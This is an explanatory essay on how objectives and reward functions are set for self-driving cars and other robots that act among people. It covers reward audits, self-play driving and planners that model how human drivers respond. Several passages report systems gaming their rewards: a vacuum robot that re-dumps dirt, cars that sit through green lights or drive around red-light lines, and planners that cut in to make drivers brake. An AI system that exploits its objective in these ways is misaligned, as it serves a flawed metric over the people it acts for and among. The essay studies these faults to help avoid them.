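# Setting Objectives for Robots That Act Among People

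## What it means to give a robot an objective

Goodrich and Schultz, in the *Live Document* edition of their survey, define human–robot interaction as the work of understanding, designing and evaluating robots that people use or work alongside. They divide the field by distance: the controllers of a Mars rover interact with it remotely, while a service robot may share a room with the people it serves. Much of the field deals with conversation, appearance and social behaviour. Another part deals with robots that plan their own movements among people, such as self-driving cars, robot arms and household machines. Such a robot needs an objective, which is a statement of what counts as doing well in a form that a computer can maximise. Somebody has to write the objective or arrange for the robot to learn it, and both tasks are hard when the robot acts among people.

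### From an objective to a movement

At each step, a planning robot's software generates candidate trajectories, predicts the outcome of each, scores the outcomes and picks the trajectory with the best score. The robot carries out the first part of that trajectory, observes what has changed, and plans again.

A trajectory is the sequence of positions and actions that a robot follows or could follow. *SparseDriveV2* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) represents a car's trajectory as a list of points at equal time intervals, so two cars that take the same bend at different speeds follow different trajectories. Its planner combines 1,024 paths with 256 speed profiles, which gives 262,144 candidates. It first scores paths and speed profiles separately to rule out clearly unsuitable ones, such as a fast profile in a traffic jam or a turning path on a straight lane, then scores the remaining combinations.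 Other planners consider far fewer candidates. PDM-Closed, which Le Large, Steiner and colleagues (2026) use in *Mosaic*, considers 15: five target speeds, from 20% to 100% of the speed limit, at each of three positions across the lane.

The scores come from a reward function, a formula that turns a predicted outcome into a number. Its ingredients are features, meaning measurable quantities such as speed or the distance to a pedestrian. Each feature has a weight, which fixes how much it counts in the total. In the simplest case the reward of a trajectory τ is a weighted sum,

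R(τ) = w₁f₁(τ) + w₂f₂(τ) + … + wₙfₙ(τ),

where each f is a feature and each w its weight, and the robot follows the τ with the highest R. Some engineers reverse the sign, call the result a cost function and minimise it. The robot's behaviour comes out the same.

Working planners are more elaborate than this. In *Mosaic*, two planners each propose a trajectory for the car. A safety check discards any proposal that would lead to an at-fault collision within two seconds. If both proposals fail, the car brakes hard in a straight line. If both pass, a formula compares them using three features, each on a scale from 0 to 1. These are time to collision (how soon the car would hit something if it held its present velocity), with a weight of 7; progress, with a weight of 5; and comfort, which depends on acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), with a weight of 2. The formula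 then multiplies the weighted average by further factors for overlap with other objects, leaving the drivable area and driving against traffic. If any of these factors is zero, the whole score is zero, however much progress the car would make. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) describes a planner with a similar layout, in which a predicted collision reduces the credit for progress and comfort, and sooner collisions reduce it more.

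The weights look like a detail, but they can decide what the car does. The planner in *SWIFT* (2026) scores the same three features with weights of 5, 5 and 2, so it differs from *Mosaic* only in how much time to collision counts. Suppose a hurried plan scores 0.6 on time to collision and 1 on both progress and comfort, while a patient plan scores 1, 0.5 and 1. With *SWIFT*'s weights the hurried plan wins, 0.83 to 0.79. With those of *Mosaic* the patient plan wins, 0.82 to 0.80. (The two systems compute their features differently, so this is a point about arithmetic and no forecast of how either car would drive.)

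### A merge, worked through

A car that needs to join a busy lane can merge tightly in front of another car, which saves its passenger 4 seconds but makes the driver behind brake at 3 m/s². Or it can wait for a gap, which saves no time and makes nobody brake. The reward is the seconds saved times one weight, minus the other driver's braking times another, so waiting scores 0.

| Weight on time saved | Weight on the other driver's braking | Score for merging | Score for waiting | The car |
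|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 − 3 = 1 | 0 | merges |
| 1 | 2 | 4 − 6 = −2 | 0 | waits |
| 1 | braking is not a feature | 4 | 0 | merges |

Doubling both weights would not change any of these choices, because only their ratio matters. The ratio is an exchange rate between one person's time and another person's discomfort. Here the car starts to wait once each m/s² of braking counts for more than one and a third seconds. Someone has to choose that rate, because no physical measurement supplies it, and the passenger and the driver behind would probably choose different ones.

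The last row has a different problem, which is that the formula omits braking. Any positive weight on time therefore makes the car merge, even if the driver behind would have to brake at 8 m/s², the deceleration that Le Large and colleagues use for an emergency stop. Tuning can't fix this because the formula has no braking term to weight. The features that Le Large and colleagues list for their own planner don't include another driver's braking either. Their time-to-collision feature would penalize some tight merges indirectly, but their comfort feature concerns the planner's own car.

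The table also depends on the car's model of people, because the figure of 3 m/s² is a prediction of what a person will do. A planner that assumed the other car would keep its speed might predict a crash and rule out the merge, whatever the weights.

### The people around the robot

People can relate to a robot in three ways, each of which affects its objective differently. The user is the person the robot serves, such as a passenger in a self-driving car or the owner of a kitchen that a household robot cleans. A bystander is someone the robot affects who did not choose to use it, such as a pedestrian or a driver who has to brake. The third group is people with authority to direct the robot, such as a police officer waving traffic through a junction. One person can hold two roles at once, like a passenger who both uses the car and orders it to pull over.

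In the applications chapter of their *Live Document*, Goodrich and Schultz use a finer list of roles. They take supervisor, operator, mechanic, peer and bystander from an earlier taxonomy by Scholtz and add mentor and information consumer. Those categories suit the design of controls and displays. The coarser division is more useful for setting an objective because it separates the person whose wishes the robot is meant to serve, the people who bear the side effects, and the people whose orders it should follow.

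Bystanders are the easiest people to overlook. In *Peek into the 'White-Box'* (2025), a field study of how passers-by respond to an uncertain robot in the street, most people on the commuter routes kept walking. Of those who noticed the robot, some stared or stopped to watch from a distance, and one took a photograph and left. A robot has only a few seconds to learn about a commuter, who may not even look up, whereas it can learn a fair amount about its owner over months in the same house.

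The engineer who writes the objective doesn't have to fill any of these roles. In a keynote abstract for CIPPRS, a Canadian society for image processing and pattern recognition, the roboticist Anca Dragan of the University of California, Berkeley, argued that designers are imperfect and often write down the wrong objective, and that the robot then usually helps someone other than the designer. Even an objective that captures exactly what the designer meant could be wrong for the person who lives with the robot.

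### Why people make the objective harder to write

A robot that welds car doors in a closed cage can also have a bad objective. People add four difficulties of their own:

- They react to the robot. A driver slows down for a merging car, so the value of the merge depends on a response that the merge itself provokes.
- They want different things. The passenger would like to arrive, the driver behind would like not to brake, and two passengers may disagree about how much hurry is worth.
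- They leave norms unstated. Someone who asks a robot to serve dinner does not think to add that it should stop in a power cut.
- Their behaviour is the robot's main evidence of what they want, and the evidence is imperfect. People make mistakes, act on habit and sometimes do things that serve no goal of theirs at all.

The dinner example comes from an article on Robohub, a robotics website, about a serving robot with a simple reward function. Such a robot might also serve empty plates, serve dishes nobody ordered, or split one dish into several to have more to serve. The article distinguishes these cases from failures of robustness, where a robot breaks down in conditions unlike those of its training. Even a perfectly robust robot would have an incentive to split the dishes. A designer can add penalties only for the tricks they have thought of.

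Inverse reinforcement learning, the standard tool for learning what people want from imperfect evidence, infers a reward function from observed behaviour. Early versions assumed that people act optimally for whatever they want. Later ones assume noisily rational choice, meaning that people usually, but not always, pick the option they value more. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Anca Dragan* episode, Dragan recalled that this simple model had worked for many robotics tasks but struggled with the video game Lunar Lander. Most players crash, so their steering would look close to random to a system trying to infer their goals and help them land. Bajcsy (2022), in *Bridging Safety and Learning in Human-Robot Interaction*, adds that behaviour varies between individuals, between environments and over time, so a model that fits one driver this year may not fit another, or the same driver later.

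Predicting what people will do is closely related to knowing what they want. Dragan argued in the same interview that people act to achieve something, so a robot's understanding of what they want is key to anticipating what they do next. She noted that not everyone in the field agrees. Her view fits the merge well, since a driver brakes to avoid a collision. It fits Lunar Lander less well, because an observer who knows that the player wants to land can infer little about the next move.

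### Where the problem's framing comes from

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) traces the worry about giving machines the wrong objective to the mathematician Norbert Wiener. He warned in 1960 that people who give a purpose to a machine they cannot easily interrupt should be sure it is the purpose they really want. The paper also cites the myth of King Midas, whose wish for a golden touch was granted literally. Its robotic example is a vacuum cleaner that earns reward for each act of cleaning up dirt. The robot's best strategy is to repeatedly dump the dirt and clean it up again.

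Suppose a robot earns one point per gram of dirt it collects, in a room with 50 grams on the floor. Cleaning the floor once earns 50 points. If the robot then empties its bin onto the carpet, it can collect the same dirt for another 50, and repeat this until the battery runs out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues took the example from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, *Artificial Intelligence*. A footnote in the first edition (Russell and Norvig, 1995) already described a version of it, in which an agent brings in a load of dirt each morning in order to clean it up. The owner cares about how clean the floor is, and scoring that would make dumping pointless. But cleanliness is harder to measure than the weight of the dirt, so designers are tempted to reward weight instead.

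Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this problem with one from the economics of incentives, where a firm rewards one thing while hoping for another. An important difference, in their view, is that employees have desires of their own whatever their contract, while a robot has only the objective that people give it. Any gap between that objective and what people want therefore comes entirely from what they know about their own wishes but have failed to convey. If anyone could write down the correct reward function, they could program it into the robot.

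Dragan identified two mistakes in how the usual picture of a robot treats people. The first is to treat them as obstacles. Clark (2017), in *The Future of AI Needs To Have More People in It*, quotes her complaint that self-driving cars handled pedestrians, other cars, rolling balls and plastic bags in the wind all as moving things to avoid. Pedestrians and drivers, unlike plastic bags, make decisions. Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, replaced the lone robot with a two-player game in which the robot and the human each have a reward function that depends on what both of them do, and neither necessarily knows the other's. A car that plans around human reactions can merge where a more cautious one would wait indefinitely.

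The obstacle view has proved more durable than this argument might suggest. The safety check in *Mosaic*, published nine years later, still forecasts that every other road user will keep its current velocity. The system scored 94.18 out of 100 on a version of nuPlan, a standard simulation benchmark, in which other cars respond to the planner by a fixed formula. It scored 54.10 on interPlan, a benchmark of unfamiliar and highly interactive scenes. That drop is consistent with Dragan's argument, but it may also have other causes, because interPlan is harder in several ways at once. A crude forecast seems to be good enough for much ordinary traffic when the planner renews it at every step.

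The second mistake is to treat people as a source of ready-made reward functions. Researchers in robotics and AI had defined a rational agent as one that maximises expected utility, and had taken the utility as given. "There is no gospel specifying utility," Dragan told Conn (2017), in *Anca Dragan Interview*. A person has to supply it, and people are bad at this, even AI experts. In an abstract for the Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *RI Seminar*, she argued that every robotics task involves human–robot interaction because a human specifies the task, which would apply even to a welding robot in a cage.

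Her remedy was for the robot to treat its objective as something to find out, using human behaviour, corrections, orders and even the written reward function as clues. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues formalised this as a cooperative game in which both players receive the same reward but only the human knows what it is. In their account, a robot that watches its owner in the morning will soon infer that the owner wants coffee, and it should make some without coming to want coffee itself.

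## Writing a driving objective by hand

Researchers who train self-driving cars often write the reward function themselves. They choose the features, guess at the weights, and give the result to a reinforcement learning algorithm, which improves a driving policy (a rule that picks an action for each situation) by trial and error. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, mostly from leading robotics and machine-learning venues. They studied ten in depth, usually writing to the researchers for details that the papers left out. They found serious faults in most of the reward functions.

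### Why a driving reward is hard to write

Driving affects many things that people care about. Knox and colleagues list progress, travel time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passenger's experience and effects on everyone outside the car. A designer has to measure each of these and combine the measurements into one number. Even progress is hard to reward well. If a car earns reward in proportion to the share of the route it completes, a taxi service that always drops its passengers halfway scores the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start, though most passengers would much prefer the second service.

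The people with a stake in the drive, including passengers, manufacturers, regulators, pedestrians and local residents, want different things, and the right balance may change with the region or the vehicle. No one has a rigorous way to tell which of two reward functions serves those people better, and Knox and colleagues found no research on how to measure this. The usual practice seems to be to train a policy and see whether its driving looks right. Standard benchmarks disagree with one another, so they don't settle the question. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, note that the CARLA driving simulator penalizes running a red light nearly as heavily as hitting another vehicle, whereas nuPlan's scoring ignores red lights.

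Much of the value of a drive also comes only at the end. If the useful feedback comes after twenty minutes, a learning algorithm can't easily determine which of thousands of steering and braking decisions contributed to the result. This tempts designers to reward behaviour that looks good along the way, such as keeping to the middle of the lane.

### Eight checks and an audit

Knox and colleagues proposed eight checks for a reward function and applied them to the papers.

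| Check | Fault to look for | Result of the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | The reward pays for a way of driving instead of an outcome | 13 of 19 papers clearly, 2 more arguably |
| Preference order | The reward ranks two trips the opposite way from nearly everyone | 7 of 9 scored a crash above staying parked |
| Risk tolerance | Driving outscores parking even at an unacceptable crash rate | 9 of 9 |
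| Loopholes | The trained policy earns reward through unwanted behaviour | One subtle case, no blatant ones |
| Missing attributes | An outcome that people care about has no term | No count |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms measure the same outcome | No count |
| Trial and error | The designer adjusts the reward until the policy looks right | 8 of 8 teams that described their process |
| Incomplete description | The paper omits part of the problem, such as when a run ends | 9 of 10 |

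A reward function that fails any of the first four checks has a definite fault, while failing any of the last four is a warning. The comparisons with parking cover nine of the ten papers because the simulated car in the tenth apparently could not crash.

Leaving an attribute out of the objective makes the car indifferent to it, as with the merging car whose formula had no term for the other driver's braking. Redundant attributes are harder to spot. If one term penalizes collisions and another penalizes repair costs, the objective counts damage to the car twice, and the designer can no longer easily tell how large the total penalty for a crash is.

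Adjusting the reward until the car drives well may be why the audit found so few loopholes, because designers who notice a car driving in circles to collect reward change the formula. But this fits the reward to one learning algorithm, one set of test roads and often a short training run. Designers then train for longer or in new settings, where nobody has checked what the same formula produces. Knox and colleagues accept the practice when watching the car teaches the designer something new about what good driving is. Other researchers have gone further, with robots that treat the written reward only as evidence of what the designer wanted.

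### Paying for behaviour instead of outcomes

Reward shaping means adding reward for behaviour that should lead to good outcomes, usually to speed up learning. Shaping rewards in the 13 papers encouraged overtaking, steering straight, staying near the lane centre and keeping away from other vehicles, among other behaviours. Each is a reasonable habit, but a good driver would break it in some situations.

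A penalty for changing lanes shows the problem, because it applies whatever the reason for the manoeuvre. Suppose a pedestrian at the kerb is behaving erratically, and the car could move one lane over. One of the audited reward functions, written for motorway driving, subtracts 0.25 for a lane change and 10 for a collision. Counting only those two terms, changing lanes raises the expected reward only if it cuts the chance of a collision by more than 0.25/10, or 2.5 percentage points. If the pedestrian has a 2% chance of stepping out, the car stays in its lane. A larger collision penalty would lower the threshold, but the lane-change penalty would still count against the safer choice. The designer presumably wanted to prevent weaving because it is uncomfortable and dangerous, and the reward could measure discomfort and danger directly.

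Legitimate terms, such as a penalty for using fuel, can also discourage a car from accelerating out of danger. But Knox and colleagues argue that people actually want to save fuel, so trading a little of it against other outcomes can leave them better off overall. With sensible weights, the penalty would hardly affect collisions. Nobody values staying in a lane for its own sake, so a car that gives up safety to do so gains nothing in return.

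One safe form of shaping, from a 1999 paper by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell, rewards the car for moving to a more promising position and subtracts the same amount for moving back. A car that drives in a circle gains nothing, so the shaping can speed up learning without changing which policy is best. Of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied in depth, eight used shaping. None of the eight described which part of the reward was shaping and which was the real objective, or discussed a guarantee of this kind. The one subtle loophole in the audit came from a shaping term. Its designers, who were training a car for a racing video game, reported that the car missed the best racing line because the reward encouraged it to stay in the middle of the track.

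### The price of a crash

The check on preference order compares two imaginary trips, one in which a car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and one in which it never leaves its parking space. Almost anyone would choose the second, yet seven of nine reward functions score the crash higher. One of the seven belongs to the racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. CIRL, a system from 2018, gives the car points equal to its speed in km/h ten times a second and deducts 100 for hitting a vehicle or a pedestrian. At 60 km/h the car earns 600 points a second, so a sixth of a second of driving offsets the penalty for a collision. Knox and colleagues estimate that crashing halfway along a 1 km route earns 16,900 points, after a further deduction for swerving into the opposite lane, while staying parked earns 0.

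The two reward functions that passed this check failed the next, which measures how often a car could crash before parking became the better choice. Suppose a car earns +1 per kilometre and −1,000 per collision. If it crashes once every n kilometres, it earns a net n − 1,000 points over that distance. A parked car earns 0, so driving scores higher than parking if the car crashes less than once every 1,000 km.

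Human drivers crash far less often than that. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite estimates of one police-reported crash per 829,000 km for drivers in the United States, and one crash per 24,800 km in San Francisco. The San Francisco estimate is based on ride-hailing trips in a dense city and probably includes minor collisions that nobody reports to the police. Under the example reward, it would therefore be worth sending out a car that crashed about 800 times as often as the national average, or nearly 25 times as often as the San Francisco drivers. Moving the break-even point to the national average would require a penalty of 829,000.

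With the weights above, the car's expected score rises if it takes any extra collision risk below 1 in 10,000 to get 100 metres further in the time available. This break-even point does not predict how often the car will crash, because the size of the penalty matters only when avoiding a collision means making less progress. If the car can avoid a collision without losing progress, any penalty is enough to make avoiding it worthwhile.

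The strictest of the nine reward functions, from a 2019 system called LeTS-Drive, penalizes time and acceleration and adds a large penalty for collisions that grows with speed. On a 40-metre route, a successful trip scores about −31, sitting still until time runs out scores −120, and crashing halfway scores about −2,342. The paper's appendix gives −516 for the crash, which leaves out the speed term, but its final answer uses the full penalty. Driving and sitting still have the same average score when the car completes about 25 trips for every crash, or one crash per kilometre. Knox and colleagues estimate that this is 2,000 times the crash rate of a drunk 16- or 17-year-old.

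Such lenient penalties have a practical purpose. A car that is just starting to learn crashes constantly, and it may learn never to move if the penalty is realistic. Knox and colleagues suggest treating the leniency as temporary shaping, with a collision penalty that starts small and rises to its true value as the driving improves, but they did not test this. They also suggest putting a price on every outcome, which would give all the terms one unit and at least make the exchange rate between them explicit. For example, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, so removing a one-in-a-million risk of death was worth $11.60.

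### Can users write the reward themselves?

Everyone in the audit was a specialist, unlike the typical owner of a household robot. Designers commonly assume that ordinary users find it easier to name a goal than to assign points. Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) tested that assumption in *Goals vs. Rewards* with 30 people, most of whom had never taken a course in AI.

Fifteen participants watched videos of a robot carrying a suitcase, a robot stacking blocks, and a self-driving car that had to collect a passenger and keep its battery charged. They tried to specify the behaviour in each video both as a goal, by listing the facts that should hold at the end, and as a reward function, by filling in a table with points for taking a given action while a given fact held. A reward function counted as correct if the best behaviour under it matched the video. The other 15 saw a goal or a reward function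 and picked the matching video from three.

The participants got 47% of the reward functions right but only 18% of the goals. Most mistakes with goals came from listing things that were true along the way but not at the end, such as the robot holding a suitcase it later put down. When Rani and colleagues changed the videos to highlight facts that stopped being true, five new participants got 73% of goals and 67% of reward functions right. In another variant, with 15 people and points for facts alone, both figures were 67%. The large gap in the main study therefore seems to come mostly from how the task was presented. Predicting behaviour was easier, with 93% correct for goals and 91% for reward functions.

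Rani and colleagues conclude that non-experts are about as good with rewards as with goals, though they call their findings preliminary. Participants took about 1.8 times as long to write a reward, and 87% found goals easier. Performance was also fairly low with both. A third of the reward functions were wrong in each of the two follow-ups and 53% in the main study, in worlds with six or seven facts, four or five actions and no chance events. None of the three tasks tested a trade-off between the user and a bystander, and matching one video doesn't show that a reward function would work in another situation.

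### Shorter rewards and far more training

Some researchers have kept the hand-written reward but simplified it, and made up for the lost guidance with an enormous amount of simulated driving. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, pay the car for one thing, the percentage of its route that it completes. At each step the reward is

r = RC × p₁ × p₂ × … − T,

where RC is the progress made in that step, each p is a factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks when the car misbehaves, and T is a penalty for ending the run badly. A car that covers 1% of the route at 4 km/h over the speed limit gets half a point instead of one. It can't earn the other half later, because a route holds only 100 points. Collisions, red lights and leaving the road end the run.

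Jaeger and colleagues compared this simpler reward with an older one, from a system called Roach, which gave the car points at every moment for matching a target speed, position and direction. At a red light the target speed was zero, so a stationary car got full points. Some policies learned to sit through the green light and wait for the next red, which is a much more blatant loophole than any in the 2021 audit. The older reward also worked badly with larger training batches (the amount of experience used for each learning step). When the batch size was quadrupled, its score on a CARLA benchmark fell from 34 to 2, while the simpler reward's score rose from 21 to 38. With 30 times more data, the simpler reward reached 64, and the car hit pedestrians about one forty-fifth as often as Roach did. A rule-based planner with inside information about the test scenarios scored 73.

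The reward is only relatively simple, since its factors also cover comfort, time to collision and distance from the lane centre. Knox and colleagues would count the last of these as shaping, and Jaeger and colleagues included it because the car otherwise ignored lanes. The reward also fails the crash-or-park check. A car that crashes halfway can keep 50 points and lose 1, which leaves 49, while a parked car gets 0. Jaeger and colleagues keep the penalty small on purpose, so that early crashes don't teach the car to stand still. They correctly point out that the best possible policy still finishes the route without any infraction, but this helps only where the car can avoid every crash. On nuPlan's 15-second scenes, their cars drove aggressively for quick progress and put less weight on avoiding collisions, until the researchers added a bonus for every moment the run continued. With the bonus,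 a parked car gets 60 points and a car that crashes halfway gets about 50.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues worked at a larger scale. In their simulator, Gigaflow, copies of one policy control all the road users and learn from meeting one another, a method called self-play. The copies drove 1.6 billion km. The reward covers reaching a destination, avoiding collisions, keeping to the lane, obeying lights and stop signs, and limiting acceleration and jerk. Each copy gets its own random weights on these terms, so some drive cautiously and others run red lights. The resulting policy beat the previous best on three benchmarks without any human driving data. With every simulated driver set to put safety first, it averaged more than 3 million km between incidents. That is better than the human figures above, but the roads were simulated and the other drivers were copies of the same policy. In the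 same month, *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) put the best reinforcement-learning drivers far below human reliability.

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) tried a similar approach on a map of Tartu, Estonia, with models a tenth of the size. Its cars scored between 17 and 30 on three CARLA benchmarks where Gigaflow had scored between 92 and 99. The penalty for running a red light applied only when a car crossed a line in its own lane, so some of the cars drove around the line through the oncoming lane.

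The Tartu reward also penalises crashes lightly. At the settings used for testing, the car loses about 2.4 points for a collision at 50 km/h and gains 0.25 for each waypoint, roughly every five seconds. About 700 metres of driving therefore makes up for a crash. Gigaflow's long crash-free distances suggest that a policy can still drive carefully under this kind of reward. Similarly, Sisask and colleagues found that raising the penalty for leaving the road made no further difference once its weight passed a quarter of its maximum. In a simulator, a car may be able to avoid crashes while losing so little progress that the exact size of the penalty hardly matters. It would probably matter more on real streets, where parked vans hide pedestrians and sensors make mistakes.

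### What the short rewards leave out

These reward functions include bystanders mainly as things to avoid hitting. Traffic rules also protect them, but the comfort terms concern the car's own motion, and no term measures how hard another driver has to brake, how long a pedestrian waits or whether a close pass frightens a cyclist.

Self-play can still produce some consideration for others, since a car that never gives way will have collisions. Sisask and colleagues tested how much it produces when the reward has no term for yielding to pedestrians. In 64 scenes with a pedestrian waiting at a crossing, the car stopped in 39%. When the pedestrian was already walking across, it yielded in 85% of scenes, mostly by passing behind them, and cut in front in the other 15%. The difference makes sense if the car is responding to collision risk, because a pedestrian waiting at the kerb poses little risk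 and the reward includes no penalty for making them wait.

In 63 scenes where two cars approached a junction, the cars never collided, but the one on the main road gave way 59% of the time even though it had priority. Hiding the stop lines changed the outcome in only one scene. Sisask and colleagues propose a penalty for driving past a waiting pedestrian, which would be fairly easy to add. They can't yet write a term for stop lines because they haven't found a general way to compute whether a car has yielded.

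Other researchers use human data to supply what the reward leaves out. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, warn that pure self-play can produce "effective but alien driving conventions incompatible with people", and they add a small amount of human driving data to the training. *SPACeR* (2025) adds a reward for driving in ways that are likely under a large model of human traffic. *SHRED* (2026) keeps to self-play but gives pedestrians and cyclists their own rewards, goals and ways of moving. Having goals makes the simulated pedestrians more realistic for a car to train with, but the car takes their delay into account only if its own reward includes that delay or if ignoring the pedestrians leads to a collision.

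## People change their behaviour in response to the robot

The outcome of a merge depends partly on how other drivers respond to it, yet many planners still treat people as moving obstacles. In *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, the roboticist Sadigh describes this as the common assumption in the self-driving industry. The forecast of where each person will go may be as crude as the constant-velocity one in *Mosaic* or may come from a large learned model, but in both cases it does not change with the car's plan.

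### Why a cautious car gets stuck

Suppose the cars in a busy lane keep 15 metres apart and a merging car needs a 25-metre gap. If its planner forecasts that the other drivers will hold their speed, it will never find a gap, because one that long opens only when a driver brakes to let the car in. A human driver gets in by edging towards the lane until someone makes room.

Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the Robot*, studied the same trouble in dense crowds, where roboticists call it the freezing robot problem. A robot crossing a station hall can forecast fairly well where each pedestrian will be in one second, but only roughly where they will be in five. The area it has to avoid around each person therefore grows as it forecasts further ahead, and in a dense enough crowd these areas join up and cover every route. The robot stops or makes a pointless detour, even though people walk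 through the same crowd easily. Better forecasts don't fully solve this, since a packed crowd may have no gap as wide as the robot until somebody steps aside. The robot needs a model in which pedestrians make room for it, as it does for them.

In *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues (2018) connect the frozen robot with self-driving cars. They note that a car can be unsafe as well as overcautious if it plans around forecasts of people's behaviour that it treats as fixed. A car that stops unexpectedly is a hazard for the driver behind.

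Brown, Broth and Vinkhuyzen (2023), in *The Halting problem*, used publicly available videos to study how human drivers react to a real self-driving car in traffic. Such videos can show that a problem occurs, but not how often. Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025), in *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*, value the study for its realism but point out that a close look at individual encounters can't replace a systematic evaluation.

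Halting can also mislead people. Scarì and colleagues cite 2017 research by Risto and others that found road users read early slowing, creeping forward and stopping short as signals of what a driver intends. A car that stops short because its planner has run out of safe routes may therefore seem to be inviting someone else to go.

### Planning around the driver's response

*Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) replaced the fixed forecast of a human driver's behaviour with a model of how the driver responds to the car. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) extended the method.

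The researchers first estimated a reward function for the human driver. They recorded one person driving in a simulator among automated cars that followed preset routes, then used inverse reinforcement learning to find the feature weights that made this driving most probable. The features were distance from the edges of the road, position in the lane, speed relative to the limit, heading, and closeness to the other car.

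On the road, the planner considers a possible plan u_R, a short sequence of steering and acceleration commands. It predicts that the driver will answer with whatever sequence u_H scores highest under the driver's own reward function R_H:

u_H*(x, u_R) = arg max over u_H of R_H(x, u_R, u_H)

Here x is the current position and motion of both cars, and "arg max" means the choice that gives the highest value. The planner then picks the plan whose predicted response is best for the robot's reward function R_R:

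u_R* = arg max over u_R of R_R(x, u_R, u_H*(x, u_R))

Like other planners, this one repeats the whole calculation at every step.

A merge with made-up scores shows how this differs from avoiding obstacles.

| The car | The driver | Car's score | Driver's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| merges | keeps speed | −100 | −100 |
| merges | brakes | 3 | −4 |
| waits | keeps speed | 0 | 0 |

A planner that assumes the driver will keep the same speed scores merging at −100 and waiting at 0, so the car waits. Sadigh and colleagues' planner first predicts how the driver would respond to a merge. For the driver, braking scores −4 and a crash scores −100, so the planner predicts that the driver will brake. Merging then scores 3 for the car, and the car merges.

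Real plans vary continuously, so the planner can't list them in a table. It starts from one plan and keeps adjusting it in whichever direction raises the score. For that it needs the rate at which the score changes with the plan, which has two parts:

dR_R/du_R = ∂R_R/∂u_R + (∂R_R/∂u_H)(∂u_H*/∂u_R)

The first part is the direct effect of the car's own movement, and the rest is the effect that comes through the driver. An obstacle-avoiding planner has only the first part. The difficult factor is ∂u_H*/∂u_R, the amount by which the driver's response shifts when the car's plan shifts. At the driver's best response no small change in u_H can improve R_H, so ∂R_H/∂u_H = 0. Differentiating that condition gives

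∂u_H*/∂u_R = −(∂²R_H/∂u_H²)⁻¹(∂²R_H/∂u_H∂u_R).

Suppose the car cuts in by an amount r and the driver picks a level of braking h, with the reward −h² − (3r − h)². This driver dislikes braking, but also dislikes braking less than the cut-in calls for. The reward is highest at h = 1.5r. The formula gives the same slope, −(6)/(−4) = 1.5, so each extra unit of cutting in produces 1.5 extra units of braking. The planner can use that slope without trying out every possible response.

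Sadigh and colleagues let the robot car lead and the driver follow, as though the driver could see the car's plan for the next moment and simply adapt to it. They chose this over solving the full two-player game between the car and the driver because that game is too slow to compute, it can have several solutions with no obvious way to choose between them, and people don't solve games in ordinary driving.

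### The manoeuvres that came out

The planner produced several manoeuvres that nobody had scripted. The car merged in front of a driver to make the driver slow down. It blocked two lanes so that the driver behind would move into a third. At an intersection it backed up slightly, which got the other driver to go first.

The researchers chose the effects, and the optimiser found actions that would produce them. To make the driver slow down, they added to the robot's reward a penalty that grew with the square of the driver's speed. To make the driver change lanes, they added a term for the driver's position across the road. But the car also learned to cut in without any such term, when its only goal was to reach its destination sooner, which is closer to the goal a commercial car would have.

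Ten licensed drivers then drove near a robot controlled by the planner, in a simulator with a top-down view, a steering wheel and pedals. They drove significantly slower when the robot's objective was to slow them down, and moved significantly further left or right when its objective was to shift them. Significantly more of them went first at the intersection when the robot backed up. Their responses were less tidy than those of a simulated driver that followed the model exactly.

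These results are good evidence that the model correctly predicts the direction of people's reactions, at least over a few seconds. They are weaker evidence about real traffic, because nobody in a simulator can get hurt, and each participant dealt with one robot car and no other drivers. Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues also found that a car's planning is more efficient when it coordinates with people than when it treats them as moving obstacles.

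### Nudging a driver to see what happens

A driver who is looking at a phone may not brake for anyone. If 5% of drivers in the example above are like this, merging without checking has an average score of 0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 100 = −2.15, so the car should wait. Waiting would be better even if only 3% of drivers were like this. A car that could tell the two kinds of driver apart would merge in front of the attentive ones, wait for the rest, and average 2.85.

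In *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016), the car learns what kind of driver it is dealing with by acting and watching the reaction. It holds a probability for each kind of driver. After each reaction, it multiplies each probability by how likely that kind of driver was to react that way, then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. The researchers also reward the car for the expected drop in entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, so that informative actions earn reward in themselves.

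Suppose the car starts with even odds that the driver is attentive, and that attentive drivers brake for a nudge 90% of the time and distracted ones 20%. If the driver brakes, the probability that the driver is attentive rises to 82%. If the driver doesn't brake, it falls to 11%. On average, the nudge removes about 0.4 of the initial one bit of uncertainty. Staying in lane and watching removes almost none, because both kinds of driver mostly carry on driving as they were.

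The car generated three probes in simulation: nudging towards the driver's lane, braking slightly in front of the driver, and inching into an intersection. Eight people aged 21 to 26 then drove near it, sometimes paying attention and sometimes playing a game on a phone. Across all conditions, the car's average estimate of the probability that a driver was attentive was 0.66 for attentive drivers and 0.34 for distracted ones. Probing gave more accurate estimates than passive watching, whether drivers were attentive or distracted. When the driver seemed distracted, the car backed off by returning to its lane, braking less or making space at the intersection.

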